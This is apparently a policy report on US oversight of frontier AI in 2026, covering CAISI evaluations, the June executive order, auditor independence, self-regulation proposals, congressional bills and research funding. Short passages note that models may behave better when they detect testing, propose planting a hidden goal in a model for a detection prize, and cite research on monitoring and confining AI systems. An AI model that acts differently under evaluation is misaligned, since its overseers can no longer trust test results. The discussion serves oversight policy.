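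The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose three authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA) and a former chief AI adviser at NIST, finds "no settled science of frontier assessment". Benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. One-off certification fails for systems that change between tests.

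More frequent testing would help. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that audits companies' technology. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes a new service that combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests suit an agent that a bank uses to answer customers, but they are less reassuring for a new frontier model because its developer may use it internally before any outsider tests it.

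A fridge also can't detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and regulators took years to catch the company. An AI model may behave better in tests even if nobody intended it to.

### NIST's framework and CAISI's tests

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which groups the work of handling AI risks under four headings:

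- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for risks and what the organisation's policies are.
- **Map:** work out where people will use the system, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test the system and keep track of the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks matter most, act on them and plan for failures.

A city that followed the framework would name an official to answer for the ambulance system, list the remote farms and dry-weather assumptions that could cause trouble, test storm calls separately and keep a way of dispatching by hand. But the voluntary framework sets no pass mark. A developer can't fail it, and so can't earn a meaningful certificate from it either. When GCRI wrote its letter, NIST was still drafting the framework, and GCRI hoped that certification would help to spread standards of this kind. Someone would first have to turn its advice into requirements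 that a company could clearly meet or miss. (The White House's changes to its vocabulary wouldn't solve this.)

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works on the measurements. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed with CAISI to pre-release evaluations of their models and to joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had already renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

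NIST and its partners have also produced new tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that grades models on data available only through the programme. Developers can't train a model on answers they have never seen, so the programme's scores should stay informative for longer. In October, the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISI to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

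In late November the centre requested comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the difference between what people can do with AI and without it. Hong and colleagues tried to measure this in their laboratory trial with beginners, and a shared method would let agencies compare such trials.

The public knows much less about what agencies do with the results. DualChem has an obvious use, but it is hard to find a public case in which an agency rejected a model or changed how it used one because of a CAISI evaluation. Without such cases, nobody outside the government can judge whether the evaluations are worth their cost.

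In May the centre had a newly appointed director, Chris Fall. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). The White House had recently asked officials there to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised doubts about their independence. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's order of 29 September that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It has still published the draft on uplift, but advice on how to test models can't replace test results.

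### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order on advanced AI, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a system for models that are unusually good at hacking:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
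2. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before others get it.

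This label marks a model as dangerous enough to need special care, which makes it close to the opposite of Energy Star. A model without the label could still be dangerous in ways the benchmark doesn't cover, such as helping someone design a toxin. The president ruled out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing. Agencies had to consult NIST when designing the system, but the order doesn't name NIST among the bodies that the NSA's director consults about individual models.

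The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier AI before release. "First" is debatable, because CAISI's agreements in May already provided for such evaluations. But the firm is probably right that the order creates substantial institutions, even though participation is voluntary. A later president or Congress could make participation mandatory without building the system from scratch.

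The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but an official gave Rozen no immediate details about what measures it would use or how it would report results. The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said it would cover the leading American models but exempt open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Open models are less capable, so the exemption may matter little at first. It will matter more as they improve, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

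On 9 September, 28 groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish the framework. The groups ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They argued that secrecy damages public trust and puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, since the largest companies might be the only ones to see the rules. They also thought Congress needed the framework to write good laws. The next day, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

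The administration has good reason to keep the test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and hackers might learn something useful. But it could still publish who decides, what kinds of capability count and what happens to a covered model, while keeping the tasks classified. The 28 groups accepted that the administration might need to withhold some of the framework.

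### Auditors and the companies they audit

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to have outsiders check their safeguards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and independent board members oversee the other three layers. The president called the voluntary accord morally binding.

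Desai points out that the accord doesn't specify who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safeguards as auditor, or agree to an audit that leaves out the worst risks, and still keep its promise. Desai's firm would profit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair.

Auditors find it harder to stay independent when the companies they audit pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies earned fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, and gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. An auditor of frontier AI has even fewer possible customers. If it audited only the accord's six signatories, losing one could cost it a sixth of its income.

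Access is another problem. In July the Council on Foreign Relations described how companies gave evaluators access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. Some have since become more open. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing a report, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

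OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator has an agreed scope and can publish its own findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These arrangements are an improvement, since someone who spends months inside a company can notice things that a two-week test would miss. However, the comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because bank examiners have a legal right to be there, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR is also on both companies' lists, which suggests that few organisations can do this work.

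The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit evaluators and handle their funding. If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse chose the evaluator, evaluators would have less to fear from reporting bad news. Contributions would have to be compulsory or long-term, because developers could otherwise stop paying a clearinghouse they disliked.

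### An industry regulator

Some people want the AI industry to regulate itself through a single body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body for frontier AI in July 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then mandatory for releasing a frontier model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Within days, the White House was reportedly considering a similar plan.

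In October the president created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and so knows FINRA well. Other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new* (2026). Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

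A standards body funded by industry could move faster than a government agency and pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, but its standards might favor the companies that fund it. The Council on Foreign Relations would therefore let industry pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, guards against industry influence by requiring public members to outnumber industry members on its board, though critics worry that public members can drift towards the industry's view.

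Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, uses the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can fill a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The example of FINRA supports this view, because the SEC oversees it. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the SEC, so a company that disliked the decisions of a new self-regulatory body could leave it.

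An AI body would also hold secrets that FINRA never has to handle. With early access to every leading company's models, it would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Putting it under the intelligence agencies would protect it better, but allied governments and the American public might then trust its findings less.

### Who volunteers, and what Congress might require

Voluntary schemes tend to attract companies that are already careful. Suppose seven careful developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year, and three careless ones each have a 2 per cent chance. The total risk is about 6.7 per cent. A scheme that halves its members' risk would reduce the total to about 6.35 per cent if only the careful developers joined, and to about 3.7 per cent if only the careless ones did.

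The problem is smaller when nearly every company joins, because customers start to wonder about those that stay out. Few companies work at the frontier, and most of the leading American ones signed the accord. But signing required little of them. A scheme that could delay a profitable release would be a much better test of which companies will volunteer.

Three proposals in Congress would give the government power over companies that don't cooperate voluntarily. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by 4 December.

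Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would prevent careless companies from opting out of testing, but it would rely heavily on tests when experts still disagree about what the results mean. A regulator with a poor test could approve a dangerous model or delay a harmless one, and official approval might make customers less careful.

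Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. This avoids writing today's imperfect tests into law, but it would probably make it harder for developers to predict which models the regulator would block.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could follow a model as it changed, so their findings wouldn't go out of date as quickly as a certificate. Unlike METR's staff, they would be there by law. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and a developer that releases a model every four months could release four more in that time.

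Any of these regulators would need people who can test frontier models well. The Council on Foreign Relations calls these people the scarcest resource and finds that they increasingly work for private companies. A regulator could train its own evaluators, but the companies they evaluate would then offer the best ones jobs.

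## Which instruments and how much money carry a recommendation into practice?

If the next national plan recommends interpretability research, the White House, an agency, Congress and proposal reviewers still have to make at least five more decisions before a university team receives any money for it. Any one of those decisions can prevent the recommendation from being carried out.

| Step | Who decides | How the recommendation can stop |
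|---|---|---|
| National plan | OSTP and the agencies | Interpretability is one of dozens of priorities |
| R&D priorities memo | OSTP and OMB | The memo leaves it out |
| Budget request | The agency, then OMB and the president | The agency favours another field or has to ask for less |
| Appropriation | Congress | Congress provides money without mentioning the topic |
| Call for proposals | Agency staff | The agency never publishes the call, or withdraws it |
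| Grant | Reviewers and political appointees | Too few proposals win, or the agency holds up the money |

If the recommendation had a 70 per cent chance of surviving each of the five steps after the plan, it would have a 17 per cent chance of reaching a laboratory. In practice the steps aren't independent, since a topic the White House cares about tends to do well at several of them.

The process is also slow. In July 2026, the White House set its research priorities for fiscal year 2028, which starts on 1 October 2027. Agencies will get that year's money then at the earliest, and one that spends the next year running a competition would make its first grants in late 2028.

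### Two memos, ten months apart

The White House called for research on AI interpretability in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Two months later, the directors of OMB and OSTP sent agencies their research priorities in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025). The areas of emphasis included "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems," robustness against attack, and better ways to evaluate AI.

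For fiscal 2028, the same two officials instead wrote mostly about using AI to do science, in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026). In its 14 pages, they never mention interpretability, the robustness of AI systems or how to keep AI under human control.

| Subject | Fiscal 2027 memo (September 2025) | Fiscal 2028 memo (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim for AI | New kinds of AI and computing, and uses of AI | AI as a tool for scientific discovery |
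| Interpretability, control and robustness | Areas of emphasis | Absent |
| Methods for evaluating AI | A priority | Absent |
| Screening for dangerous DNA and other biochemical products | A priority | Absent |
| Ethics and social effects of AI | Absent | Absent |

In their memo, Kratsios and Vought wanted to avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". An official could reasonably count interpretability among those subfields, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have teams working on it, though those teams now favour work that is useful sooner. Kratsios and Vought also tell agencies to favour work that industry is unlikely to pursue, and to spend a larger share on basic research in fields such as computer science. A team could cite those two priorities when asking for long-term interpretability funding.

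Agencies can still request money for a topic the memo leaves out, such as interpretability, but officials who want to do so have lost their easiest argument.

The DARPA programme that the White House ordered in the Action Plan also gave the recommendation a more direct route into practice. Assigning the work to a named agency with its own budget probably helped more than including a phrase in a memo to every agency.

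### The Genesis Mission

The 2028 memo centres on the Genesis Mission, which the president launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The Energy Department is building the mission's platform, which connects supercomputers, laboratories, scientific data and AI tools.

More than 15 agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to the White House (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, or about one in 18 (The Next Web, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

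The White House listed 18 scientific challenges, including childhood cancer, longer-lasting bridges and new materials. None is about making AI safe or studying its social effects, but some overlap with what commenters wanted. One is the early detection of biological threats, which Hopkins and Inglesby had asked for, and work on the power grid and efficient chips could reduce AI's environmental impact.

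The $5 billion is not all new money. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that it will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is set to fall. The Energy Department is providing over $250 million for research awards, according to AIP, a physics organisation. The Pentagon expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. Those sums include a biosecurity computing system, which Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, puts at $30 million in 2026 and $150 million in 2027.

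Companies and other partners have promised another $800 million or more, though some of this may not be cash. Google's share, for example, is $40 million in AI use and cloud credits.

Money that NSF moves into Genesis is no longer available for interpretability research unless a project serves both purposes. For example, a team that builds a model to predict the properties of new materials might also study how the model reaches its predictions, which would help chemists decide when to trust them.

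### What agencies report as AI research

Each year NITRD collects figures from the agencies for a report to Congress. The latest, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), sorts federal computing research into 12 categories, one of which is AI.

| Fiscal year | AI category ($ million) | NSF's part of it ($ million) | NSF's share | AI work in other categories ($ million) | All AI research ($ million) |
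|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 2,237.0 | 550.0 | 24.6% | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
| 2025, estimated | 2,357.4 | 549.4 | 23.3% | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| 2026, requested | 1,834.0 | 412.0 | 22.5% | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

Agencies put each programme's money in the category that fits its main purpose, then estimate how much of the research outside the AI category also advances AI. For 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported $1,323.2 million for managing and analysing large collections of data, and counted $533.1 million of that as AI-related. NIH accounts for more than half of the AI work in other categories, so the government's total depends heavily on how NIH makes these estimates.

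The last row of the table shows what the president asked for in May 2025. Congress had passed its own budget for the year before the Council published the report in May 2026. The 22 per cent drop in the AI category is therefore a proposed cut, and the actual drop may have been much smaller. If NSF alone had kept its AI spending at the 2025 level, the category would have come to about $1,971 million.

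### What Congress enacted

The president asked for $3.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, a cut of 57 per cent. Congress provided $8.75 billion, only 3.4 per cent less than the year before, according to the *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social scientists. Funding for NSF's main research account was level, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. COSSA shows a 14 per cent cut to that account, but its 2025 figure seems to include education programmes, and without them it also shows level funding.

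Congress funds NSF through six accounts, such as research, education and construction, but none specifically for AI, so nobody can look up how much of this money it meant for AI. The documents that accompany the law give sums for a few programmes, including $30 million for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and models. They also list at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, with up to $10 million to expand it through CAISI (Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*).

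The wording of a funding instruction matters as much as the sum. The strongest instruction is a minimum in the law itself, such as the "not less than" $33,024,000 that the bill in the Congressional Record (2026) set aside for Energy Star, the appliance scheme. NIST's $55 million is also a minimum, but Congress put it in the explanatory statement that accompanies the law. CAISI's $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could spend less and still follow the instruction.

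The Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) records that the House committee "encourages" NSF to support research on AI's social effects. This is the weakest kind of instruction, and the passage gives no amount. Committee instructions like this one still apply unless the final agreement changed them, but NSF could comply while spending very little on the subject.

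For 2027 the president again asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half, to just under $4 billion. NSF would spend $655.2 million of that on AI, less than it planned to spend in 2025, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Congress did not follow the president's last request, so this one is a poor guide to what NSF will receive.

NIST's AI work would do better under the president's request, which would raise its funding from $56 million to $73 million. Most of the increase would go to CAISI, whose budget would rise to $27 million. The money would help pay for evaluations of American and foreign models and for 34 new staff positions in NIST's AI work. A group of House members also asked for full funding of NIST's work on AI, including interpretability and testing (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026)). Testing has an advantage over most other safety research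 because a small centre with its own budget is easy for legislators to support and outsiders to follow.

### After Congress has provided the money

An appropriation doesn't guarantee that researchers receive the money. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave NSF $234 million, labelled as emergency funding, for research facilities and equipment. The president decided that the purpose was not an emergency and cancelled the funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

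At a hearing in July 2026, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that had been held up. He said he did not know the details but that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds.

Congress tried to prevent such problems in the 2026 budget. Agencies had to submit a spending plan within 45 days, and they need the committees' permission to cut any programme that the explanatory statement lists. These rules should protect NAIRR, which has a listed sum, but they do little for NSF's interpretability research because the statement lists no sum for it.

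The call for proposals is the next danger, because an agency can archive it, as NSF did with its main programme on responsible technology.

Those who can apply may be much less likely to win a grant. NSF estimates that under the 2027 budget request it would fund 7 per cent of proposals, down from 18 per cent. With a budget cut that large, calling a topic a priority would do little to guarantee its funding. If 200 teams proposed interpretability projects, 36 would win grants at the old rate and 14 at the new one. To keep all 36, NSF would have to fund interpretability proposals at more than two and a half times its average rate, and other fields would lose grants as a result.

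Political appointees now have more say over who wins federal grants. An executive order of August 2025 requires senior appointees to review discretionary grants, and OMB has proposed rules that, according to Kovac, would let appointees choose the winners instead of expert reviewers. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios replied that too few proposals aim for a breakthrough, and that NSF will still judge proposals on merit.

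Kratsios's concern about caution is reasonable, since panels that need to agree often favour safe projects. But an appointee is not obviously a better judge of an unusual idea in interpretability, and could reject a good project because it sounded like criticism of the AI industry. The "golden ticket" in the 2028 memo is a more promising remedy. It lets a single technical reviewer recommend a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down.

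### How much goes to safety and to ethics?

The NITRD report has no budget line for safety or ELSI. It divides money by agency and by technical field, and both subjects cut across those divisions. An interpretability grant would probably appear under AI, and a study of attacks on AI under cybersecurity. A study of how far nurses trust a diagnostic program would probably appear under human-computer interaction. The Council names interpretability in its description of the AI category but gives no amount for it.

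Another problem is that officials may define safety research differently. One might include a grant to make a medical model less likely to fail on blurred scans, while another might call that work ordinary engineering.

Federal agencies spent roughly $42 million to $126 million on AI safety in 2025, if safety's share of federal AI money is the same as its estimated share of AI publications, 1 to 3 per cent. This assumes that federal research resembles AI research in general and that a safety paper costs as much to produce as any other. Including all of NIST's AI work, on the grounds that most of it concerns measurement and testing, would add $47 million and bring the total to about $90 million to $170 million.

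NSF's dedicated programmes are the best starting point for estimating federal spending on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of AI. The first round of its responsible technology programme awarded more than $18 million, and its smaller programme on research ethics expected to award $5.4 million. Together these amounts equal about 0.6 per cent of the roughly $4 billion a year that agencies report for AI. This share includes work on other technologies and money from foundations, which paid for part of the first programme, but it leaves out ELSI work funded through some university AI institutes and ordinary grants. NSF has archived both programmes, so spending is probably lower now. Applying the 5 per cent share that Congress required for the genome project to all federal AI research would provide about $210 million a year.

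These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Agencies could replace them with real figures at little cost by giving each grant one or more labels, such as "safety" and "ELSI", and publishing the totals. Kratsios and Vought have already asked agencies to compare their grants with the unsolved problems in each field and map the gaps, and an agency must count its safety research before it can say whether that research is neglected.

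### Conditions, computing time, prizes and purchases

Agencies can act on a recommendation by funding a grant programme or by attaching conditions to research money, as they do with DNA screening and as Stanford does with ethics review. A condition costs the agency little and reaches teams that would never apply for a safety grant. To support interpretability research, an agency could require anyone who trains a large model with public money to let other researchers examine the model's internals.

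NAIRR offers computing time and other resources, which an interpretability team may need more than cash. It has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to the Wilson Center. Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors supply resources, so the programme has more to offer than its $30 million appropriation alone would buy. A team could use it to study an open model in detail, but not a company's newest model.

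Prizes suit problems with a clear finish. For example, an agency might train a hidden goal into a model and reward the first team to find it. Kratsios and Vought want prizes to attract at least three private dollars for every federal one, which would mean at least $15 million in private money for a $5 million prize. But a prize pays only the winner, and only at the end, which favours companies and rich universities over small laboratories that have to pay their students every month. Prizes also work badly for research whose goal is hard to define, such as a general theory of how neural networks represent ideas.

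The 2028 memo also recommends changes to ordinary grants. "Fast grants" would require an application of only a few pages and take less than a month to review. That would partly answer the objection that federal research is too slow for AI. The memo favours grants of five years or more, with all the money set aside at the start.

Those long grants would suit basic interpretability research, but they are expensive to introduce. With $10 million a year, an agency could support ten teams at $1 million each and renew them annually. If it set aside five years of funding for each team at the start, it could support only two in the first year and would not reach ten until the fifth.

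Agencies with at least $3 billion for research in 2026 had until 19 October to send the White House a plan for putting these methods into practice. The plans cover how agencies fund research, so an agency could adopt every method in the memo without supporting any interpretability projects.

Government purchases can influence companies directly, which research grants rarely do. An agency could promise to buy the first monitoring tool that catches a certain share of an AI agent's forbidden actions. The General Services Administration (GSA) has negotiated agreements that give agencies access to commercial AI systems, so agencies already have a way to make such purchases. But the Wilson Center notes that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from the AI they had bought. An agency that doesn't record which products worked will struggle to write better requirements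 for the next ones.

### One year of the Action Plan

As of late August 2026, the administration had completed only seven of the 103 recommendations in its own AI Action Plan, according to the Wilson Center's audit. It had partly carried out 54, and nine more were in progress. The Center could not verify the other 33.

The Center counts a recommendation as "complete" when the government has produced the public output it called for, such as guidelines or a new programme. The audit could therefore record progress on a recommendation to expand interpretability research before any researcher had been paid. Most of the evidence is guidance, requests for information, calls for proposals and similar steps. The Center found much less evidence that agencies had spent money, trained workers or improved their purchasing.

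Agencies may have carried out some of the 33 unverifiable recommendations in secret, particularly in national security, and may have ignored others. The audit gives every recommendation the same weight, so a request for information counts as much as a new power line. It stopped in August, so it missed later actions such as the November DNA screening policy.

Even so, the pattern fits the history of interpretability funding. The administration made the least visible progress where it needed appropriations, construction or the agreement of others. The Center suggests that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. The report would be far more useful if agencies also had to state their spending on each one.

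## How do public comments reach the plan, and do they change it?

Anyone can send the government a recommendation for the national AI research plan. Officials promise to consider it, but they don't have to follow it, answer it or tell the sender who read it. Still, a few comments have clearly influenced the plan. The total number is much harder to determine, because officials often had other reasons to write what commenters had asked for.

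### From the notice to the draft

The government collects comments through a request for information (RFI). The notice for the next plan, in the Federal Register (2025), shows how one works:

1. NITRD's office publishes a notice that explains what the plan is for and suggests topics.
2. People have a fixed time to reply, in this case 30 days. Each person or institution may send one response. The office hoped for two pages and accepted up to ten.
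3. Every commenter includes a statement that lets the government publish the response and reuse its contents "without attribution".
4. Staff take out duplicates, irrelevant responses and confidential material, and post the rest online.
5. Officials read the responses and write the plan.

The public can check every stage except the one in which officials read the comments and write the plan. The fullest official description of that stage is in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), the update from the first Trump administration. Heads of departments, AI leaders from the agencies and managers of research programmes reviewed the comments together. The agencies also reviewed the old plan themselves, which gave them a second chance to shape the new one that the public did not have.

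### No duty to answer

An agency making a binding rule has to treat comments more seriously. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it usually publishes the proposed rule, takes comments and explains the final version. Courts also expect it to answer significant comments, meaning those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were right. For example, an agency might propose that every city test its ambulance software in storms, and one city might send evidence that the test is unreliable. If the agency adopted the rule without answering that comment, a court could throw the rule out.

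A request for information (RFI) does not propose anything, and a research plan imposes no duties on the public, so the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) would have had nothing to challenge in court if officials ignored its letter.

Even in rulemaking, an agency can answer a comment and still reject it. The political scientists Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies seemed to change their rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. Businesses have less at stake in a research plan than in a rule, so the bias may be weaker there. But a small nonprofit also has less protection, because nobody has to explain why its advice wasn't used.

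### Same process, different questions

The government asked for comments on the R&D plan in 2018, 2022 and 2025. It separately asked for comments on the AI Action Plan, and the drafters of the next R&D plan are supposed to consider those comments too.

| Request | Open for comments | Responses | What the government wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D plan, 2018 | From September 2018 | Nearly 50 | Whether to revise the 2016 plan, and how |
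| R&D plan, 2022 | 2 February to 4 March (30 days) | Over 60 | Ways to revise and improve the plan |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | 6 February to 15 March (37 days) | 10,068 | Policy actions to keep America dominant in AI |
| R&D plan, 2025 | 29 April to 29 May (30 days) | 333 | Ways to rewrite "the previous administration's" plan |

The questions in the requests for comment changed more than the timetable did. NITRD's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) left open whether the plan needed revising. NITRD's *Request for Information to the Update of the National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022) invited comments from researchers, from academic, state and industry groups, and from people "directly affected by" AI research.

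Officials also held two online sessions in 2022, at which anyone who registered could speak for three minutes, long enough to name a problem but too short to defend a detailed solution. NITRD's *Listening Sessions on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2022) says officials particularly wanted to reach groups "too often left out of the conversation". Each session lasted four hours, so at most 160 people could speak across the two.

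The requests for comment had a different tone in 2025. According to NITRD (2025), the Action Plan request was partly meant to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies. The R&D request that followed was about how to make the country the unrivalled leader in AI, and its example topics did not include ethics.

Commenters respond to cues like these. The three policy research groups that wrote about safety in 2025 all presented their proposals as ways to keep America's lead. The government had stopped asking about ethics by 2025, so the difference between that year's comments and those of 2022 does not show that the public had lost interest in the subject.

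The length limit also matters. GCRI's 2022 letter, at eight pages with 41 footnotes, would also have met the 2025 limit, but it was four times the preferred length.

### Who commented, and what they wanted

The government has published very little analysis of the comments. In 2019 the Council listed common themes, including trustworthy AI, datasets, the workforce and partnerships with companies. In 2023 it reported that a majority of responses, meaning at least 31 letters, "referred to" ethics or safety. Even a long letter about computer chips would count toward that majority if it mentioned privacy once.

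In 2023 the Council also described the commenters in almost the same words as in 2019. Both times it listed researchers, research organisations, professional societies, civil society organisations and individuals, in that order, and said that many of them had reaffirmed the plan's "analysis, organization, and approach". This may have been true both times, but the repeated wording doesn't suggest a careful count of the responses.

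The 2025 figures include even less information about who commented. Regulations.gov, the government's comment website, received 350 responses on the R&D plan. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* contains 333 after the removal of duplicates and irrelevant submissions, though NITRD's list of publications gives the number as 332. For the Action Plan, NITRD's page gives a total of 10,068 responses but no breakdown. Most of those probably came from private individuals, since 10,000 organisations are unlikely to have a view on AI policy.

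The drafters of the next plan therefore have about 10,400 responses to consider. At five minutes each, reading them would take one person about five months. OSTP has 33 positions. Staff will almost certainly have to sort, sample or summarise the responses, perhaps with AI, and could easily miss a request on the seventh page of a letter.

The responses are online, so outsiders could do a better analysis than the government has published. Two researchers could each read the same random sample of 100 letters on the R&D plan, list every request and compare their lists. With that sample, they could estimate the share of letters containing a request for ethics research to within about eight percentage points. Once the new plan comes out, they could check which requests it includes and which it leaves out.

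### Five requests from one letter

GCRI's letter is a useful test because it made specific requests and the government updated the plan 14 months later.

| GCRI's request in 2022 | 2019 plan | 2023 plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the energy use and climate effects of larger models | Energy-efficient hardware, but no heading on the environment | A heading on sustainable AI, and a call for standards on energy use | Added |
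| Support certification, as LEED does for buildings | A chapter on standards, but no heading on certification | Research to make certification feasible, with LEED as an example | Added |
| Teach engineers about ethics and ethicists about AI | Cooperation between the two groups | A heading on teaching both | Added |
| Keep safety research up to date as AI advances | Safety methods that "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI" | Testing methods that can scale, and a mention of existential risk | Already there |
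| Debate the moral status of nonhumans | Absent from the ethics chapter | Absent from the ethics chapter | Left out |

The passage on training is the closest match. GCRI wrote that "it is vital for" engineers "to be conversant in" ethical, legal and societal topics. The Council used both phrases in the same way about people who develop, use and oversee AI. Both texts also argue, in the same order, that engineers need to know about ethics, other experts need to know about the technology, university courses don't teach both, and the government should therefore support programmes that do.

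The certification passage suggests that GCRI's comment influenced the Council. The Council used LEED, the green-building certification, as a possible model for a voluntary AI scheme. LEED was one of GCRI's three examples, and most people writing about AI would not think first of green buildings.

The Council discussed energy in the chapter on standards as well as in its short passage on sustainable computing. It said the energy efficiency of AI models was still "poorly quantified", and cited a study in which a language model's carbon footprint nearly doubled once researchers counted the manufacture of the equipment and the power it used while idle.

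The safety row shows how misleading a search for key words can be. In 2019 the Council kept a passage from the 2016 plan on AI that might rewrite its own software. It called for four kinds of research:

- monitoring that checks whether a system still follows its designers' goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods for a system to learn what people value
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself

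In 2023 the Council replaced this with a paragraph that mentions existential risk and concludes that long-term risks need more research. The older version gave researchers more ideas for projects to propose, although the explicit mention of existential risk looks like a gain for GCRI's cause.

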